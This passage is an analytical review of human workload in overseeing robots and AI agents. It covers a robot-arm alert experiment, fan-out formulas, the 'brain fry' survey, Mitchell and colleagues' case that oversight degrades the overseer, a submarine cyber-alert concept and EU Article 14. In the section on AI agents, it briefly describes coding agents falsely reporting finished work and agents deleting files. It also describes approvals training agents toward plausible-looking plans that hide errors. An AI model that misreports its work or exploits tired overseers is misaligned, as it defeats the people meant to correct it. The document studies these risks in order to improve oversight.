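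In two thirds of the trials, participants also had to answer spoken alerts, which came every 8 to 15 seconds. The routine alert was a connection test, which they could answer with either of two buttons. The emergency alerts were "temperature high" and "oxygen low", each with its own button. The remaining trials had no alerts. Each participant did all 12 combinations of control mode, target size and alert level.

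The trials without alerts isolate the cost of monitoring. Some people are slower with a joystick than others, and a small target takes longer whether or not anyone is listening for alarms. He and colleagues therefore compared each person's time with alerts to the same person's time without them, for the same control mode and target:

slowing = (time with alerts − time without alerts) ÷ time without alerts

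Someone who needs 40 seconds per rock without alerts and 45 seconds with them has slowed by 12.5%.

| Target and alerts | Slowing with joystick | Slowing with gaze assistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large target, routine alerts | 12.1% | 1.7% |
| Large target, emergency alerts | 20.2% | 7.1% |
| Small target, routine alerts | 11.9% | 1.0% |
| Small target, emergency alerts | 2.7% | 1.2% |

Averaged over all four rows, alerts slowed people significantly more with the joystick (p = 0.020). None of the four differences was significant on its own after correction for multiple comparisons. The last row is odd because the harder alerts should have slowed joystick users more than the routine ones did. With 16 people and one trial per combination, this could be chance.

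Less slowing doesn't necessarily mean people had more spare capacity. Alerts came about every 11.5 seconds on average, and a routine one took about 1.4 seconds to answer. A person who stopped moving the joystick for each answer would need about 14% longer, which is close to the 12% observed. With gaze assistance, the robot kept moving while the person answered, so people could have been equally busy in both modes and still have slowed down only with the joystick.

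The answers to the alerts are a more direct test of spare capacity, and they didn't differ clearly between the modes. Accuracy was high in both (p = 0.74 for the difference). Response times to routine alerts were almost identical, at 1.42 seconds. Response times to emergency alerts were longer, at 1.54 seconds with gaze assistance and 1.67 with the joystick, but the difference between these increases wasn't significant. The experiment by He and colleagues had no condition in which people only answered alerts, so it can't show how much controlling the arm delayed the answers.

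The workload ratings did differ, with an average raw TLX of 18.3 with gaze assistance and 32.5 with the joystick. But people filled in the form once for each control mode, after all 12 trials, so each score covers trials with and without alerts and doesn't show how much the alerts added. A rating after every trial would have allowed the same subtraction for workload as for time.

Gaze assistance, the mode with the lower workload, was faster but less precise than the joystick. With the small target, people placed 126 of 144 rocks correctly using gaze assistance and 135 using the joystick. Across all conditions, they needed 18 seconds per rock with gaze assistance and 48 with the joystick.

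In this experiment, a sound signaled every problem. Someone who watches several machines often has to notice a fault without a sound to alert them, so the results are better evidence about interruptions than about vigilance.

### How many machines one person can run

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can operate at once. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, derives it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore its performance.

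fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each machine can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 12 ÷ 4 + 1 = 4. After helping the first machine, the person has just enough time to help three others before the first needs help again.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) applies neglect time to multitasking in general, because a person can spend the time when a robot doesn't need attention on any other job.

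A person with four such machines has no free time, because four interactions of 4 minutes fill the whole 16-minute cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. Three machines would keep this person busy 75% of the time, and two machines 50%. A cautious manager would therefore assign two machines instead of the four the formula allows.

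Cummings and Mitchell also found that the formula leaves out waiting. A machine in trouble may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed the trouble. They add this time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each interaction involves two extra minutes of waiting and reorientation, the example becomes 12 ÷ (4 + 2) + 1 = 3.

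They tested the change in a simulation where people supervised four drones on a bombing mission. Including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67%, and most of the waiting occurred because operators had lost track of the situation. The prediction still fell by 36% in a highly automated version where operators handled only exceptions. More automation can reduce the number of machines waiting for help, but an operator still has to notice that they need it.

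Interaction time also varies. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. They expect the first two to take longer as robots are added. If every extra machine added half a minute to each interaction, an interaction would take 5.5 minutes with four machines, and the formula would give 3.2 machines instead of 4.

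Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first gave a simulated robot a random goal and timed how long it ran before getting stuck. These times were too long because real users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and users who didn't trust the robot gave it shorter jobs. Olsen and Wood then timed robots in actual use, from each command until the robot stopped making progress or received a new command.

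A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot can be left alone for longer because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. One person could then run more robots without getting more done.

### Where AI agents break the assumptions

Cummings and Mitchell assume that the machines are identical and independent, and they offer the result only as an upper limit. Crandall and Cummings (2007) make the same two assumptions about robots. Neither assumption is safe for AI agents. When two agents work on the same software, each can change code that the other relies on, so the developer can't review one agent's work without understanding the other's. Mitchell and colleagues describe groups of agents that fail to pass on information, and errors that spread through the later steps of a plan.

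The formula also requires a known neglect time. A robot that has stopped moving is easy to spot, but a coding agent may report that it has finished when part of the work is missing. If the developer believes the report, the agent's neglect time will seem longer than it is, and the developer will seem able to manage more agents than they can. The consequences of neglect also differ, since a stuck robot mostly loses time, while an agent that has misunderstood its task can go on deleting files.

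The formula also uses the average interaction time, which can hide occasional long interactions. Suppose nine reviews of an agent's work take 1 minute each and the tenth takes 31 minutes. The average is still 4 minutes, as in the example, so the formula still gives 4 agents. But during the 31-minute review, every other agent runs past its 12 minutes of neglect time.

Fan-out may still be useful for ruling out unrealistic staffing. If an overseer couldn't keep up even with identical, independent agents that never failed silently, the same number of real agents will be harder to oversee.

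### The "brain fry" survey

Some office workers say that overseeing AI exhausts them. The best-known figures come from *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, a Harvard Business Review article for which Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates of AI Brain Fry, Report Finds*, the survey took place in January 2026 and 41% of the respondents were leaders.

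Workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose jobs involved little, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. It is less clear what they were overseeing, because sources describe oversight differently. ITPro describes it as directly supervising AI agents. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives reading and interpreting a language model's text as an example of high oversight, and an agent that completes administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. If Rogelberg's description is right, many of the most burdened workers may have been checking a chatbot's drafts rather than watching several agents.

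The percentages are also hard to translate into workload. Isarta's *Brain Fry* reports that, for productivity, workers rated their agreement from 1 to 5. If they rated mental effort the same way, 14% more effort could mean an average of 4.0 instead of 3.5. The productivity scores were 3.3 with one AI tool, 3.8 with two, 4.1 with three and 3.7 with four or more. The score with four or more was still higher than with one, though Rogelberg writes that productivity "plummeted" with the fourth tool.

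Bedard and colleagues also asked AI users whether they had ever had mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools, beyond their cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% answered yes, a figure unrelated to the 14% difference in mental effort. Because of the question's wording, anyone who answers yes also attributes the fatigue to AI. The question also covers any time in the past, so one bad afternoon counts as much as a daily problem. ITPro reports rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers and leaders.

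The survey can't show that oversight caused the strain. Bedard and colleagues questioned people only once and didn't assign them different amounts of AI oversight. Workers with demanding jobs may supervise more AI but be tired for other reasons. Bedard told Axios that the team began the work partly because they saw the problem in high performers, who may well have had heavier workloads already. Exhausted people may also remember doing more checking than they did. An employer could get better evidence by giving the same workers heavy and light oversight in alternate weeks, in random order, and asking about their workload every day.

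The researchers also have an interest in the subject. They come from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside. Their remedies include redesigned jobs and more support from managers, which companies hire consultancies to help with. After the survey came out, the human resources publication UNLEASH (2026) interviewed one of the researchers, a BCG partner, about what organisations should do. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but an independent survey would be welcome.

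The strain seems to be temporary. Isarta quotes Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, who co-wrote the study, as saying it goes away when people take a break. Workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks reported less burnout.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee AI agents are at risk of both fatigue that ends with a break and a more serious, lasting loss of ability. They also argue that the way companies build and use agents makes the problem worse.

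One argument is that, within a single session, the agent asks for approval so often that the overseer stops paying attention to the requests, while plans, tool results and written reasoning arrive faster than anyone can read them. Over months, the overseer also does less of the underlying work and gets out of practice, as Bainbridge warned would happen to plant operators. The overseer therefore becomes less able to catch mistakes as the agent takes on more work.

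Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's operators didn't face, though they present it as a possibility rather than something anyone has observed. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. A tired overseer tends to approve a plan that reads smoothly, so training could reward smooth wording over sound planning. The new agent's mistakes would then be harder to spot, and approvals would become an even worse guide to quality.

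Part of their evidence comes from people who used chatbots, not from people who supervised agents. For example, they cite a study that found less connectivity between brain areas when people wrote essays with a language model. As with the students who programmed with ChatGPT, the lower connectivity could simply mean the AI did some of the work.

Mitchell and colleagues' slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", also combines two causes, lost practice and fatigue. A developer who stops writing code loses practice even if a colleague writes it instead, so the loss of skill may come from delegating the work rather than overseeing it. Careful review might even preserve some skill. The remedies differ, since regular practice without AI would help with lost skill, and breaks or rotation would help with fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend all of these.

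Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and the user has to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These points show that the task is harder, but not that people can't learn it. Adapting can also mean checking less, as Strayer and colleagues' drivers may have done after weeks with a Level 2 car.

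Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with others who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, but note that overseers are still tired when they judge an explanation, and that an explanation can be wrong or make people trust the agent too much. Better tools also don't shorten a long session. The drone simulation supports their view, since operators of the highly automated version still lost time by failing to notice problems.

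The most ambitious objection is that well-aligned AI won't need human overseers. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also doubt that training on human preferences can replace oversight, because people often prefer fluent and agreeable answers that make them less sceptical. This is a good argument against relying on approvals from tired people, but a weaker one against a method that could verify an agent's behaviour without them.

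The paper's most useful contribution to measurement is a list of warning signs that need no questionnaire or sensor. An overseer may spend less time on each review while approving just as often, take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex, or ask for no more information when more is at stake. Faster reviews could also come from experience, so a company would also need to plant known errors and check whether the overseer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse in performance reviews.

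### Estimating a submariner's load from the submarine

Another way to avoid body sensors is to estimate workload from what is happening around the person. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose this in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* for a sailor who operates a submarine's combat systems and, in their concept, also watches a display of cyber alerts. The display covers nearly a thousand devices, and its alerts range from serious intrusions to outdated printer software. AI would investigate each alert and write out its reasoning for the sailor to check.

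The submarine already records most of what the estimate would use:

| Ship data | Signs of high load | Signs of low load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | Periscope depth, or moving on the surface | Deep |
| Other vessels being tracked | More than 15 | Fewer than 5, or all of them far away |
| Manoeuvres | Three or more in the past hour | – |
| Emergencies | Torpedo in the water, or someone overboard | – |
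| Training | – | Training displays in use |

When the estimated load is high, the system would handle more of the minor alerts by itself and, for a serious alert, show the sailor only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning. When the load is low, the sailor would review more alerts in full. The system would also use the submarine's outside connections to estimate separately the chance of a real attack. During a routine radio session, load is low but an attack is more likely, so more alerts would reach the sailor. During a torpedo attack with no outside connection, minor alerts would wait.

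Nobody has tested whether this approach works. Conklin and colleagues call their main claim a hypothesis and say the rules need calibrating against recorded data and people's performance. The rules can also conflict, since 20 distant vessels would count as both high and low load.

A bigger weakness is that the system treats low load as high capacity. A sailor on a quiet watch in deep water may be bored or drowsy, and the system would then send that sailor more to review. The extra work might help by giving the sailor something to do, or the sailor might approve everything. The estimate also covers the whole control room, so it would be the same for a rested sailor and one who hadn't slept.

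Conklin and colleagues suggest that the conditions that overload the sailor also cut the submarine off from experts on shore, but their own rules only partly support this. Under those rules, the sailor's load is low when the submarine is deep, where it may have no link to shore, and high at periscope depth, where it may be able to call for help.

An attacker might also exploit the system. The rules exclude the number of non-cyber alerts, partly because attackers might influence such signals, but the proposed engine still uses alert volume to estimate the sailor's capacity. If that volume includes cyber alerts, an attacker could trigger many of them to make the sailor seem overloaded, and the system would then hide more of the minor ones. Conklin and colleagues propose keeping every hidden alert for a later audit and requiring the sailor to review a sample regularly, which would help uncover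 such an attack, though perhaps not in time.

To test the idea, researchers could plant intrusions in a training simulator and see whether sailors miss more of them when the ship data indicate high load. A system that uses the load estimate would also have to outperform one that uses only the AI's confidence, which is the comparison Conklin and colleagues set.

### What EU law asks of overseers

Legal duties will soon support the work of some overseers under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse the output.

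These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

None of the abilities in that summary involves measuring the overseer's workload. Mitchell and colleagues criticise rules of this kind because they describe what overseers must be able to do but don't address whether overseers realistically can do it at each decision. An overseer may have a stop button, good training and full authority, but still be responsible for more agents than one person can follow. A company could check for this by recording how much of the time its overseers are busy and how many planted errors they catch, then seeing how both change when it gives them another agent.
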